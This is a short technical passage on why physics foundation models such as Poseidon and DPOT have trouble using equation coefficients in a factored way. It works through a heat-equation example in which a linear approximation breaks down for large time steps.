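Factoring faces two obstacles. First, MPP, DPOT, Poseidon and GPhyT receive frames without coefficients, so there is nothing to factor. Equation-aware networks receive coefficients and use them to scale and shift internal channels, but this doesn't force the output to depend on them in the right way. Second, an equation is often linear in its coefficients, but its solution after a time step usually isn't. Under the heat equation, a smooth wave of temperature shrinks by a factor e^(−αt) over time t, where α is the equation's coefficient. The linear approximation 1 − αt is close when αt = 0.1 (0.90 against a true value of 0.905)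 but not when αt = 2 (−1 against 0.135). Trede and colleagues prove that models can't avoid this mismatch if they jump from one state to the next with weights linear in the parameter, and derive an estimate of how far such models can extrapolate before it matters. A foundation model that predicts a rate of change and takes short steps could use factored coefficients almost directly, but one that jumps to a distant time, as Poseidon can, would need another way to build them in.
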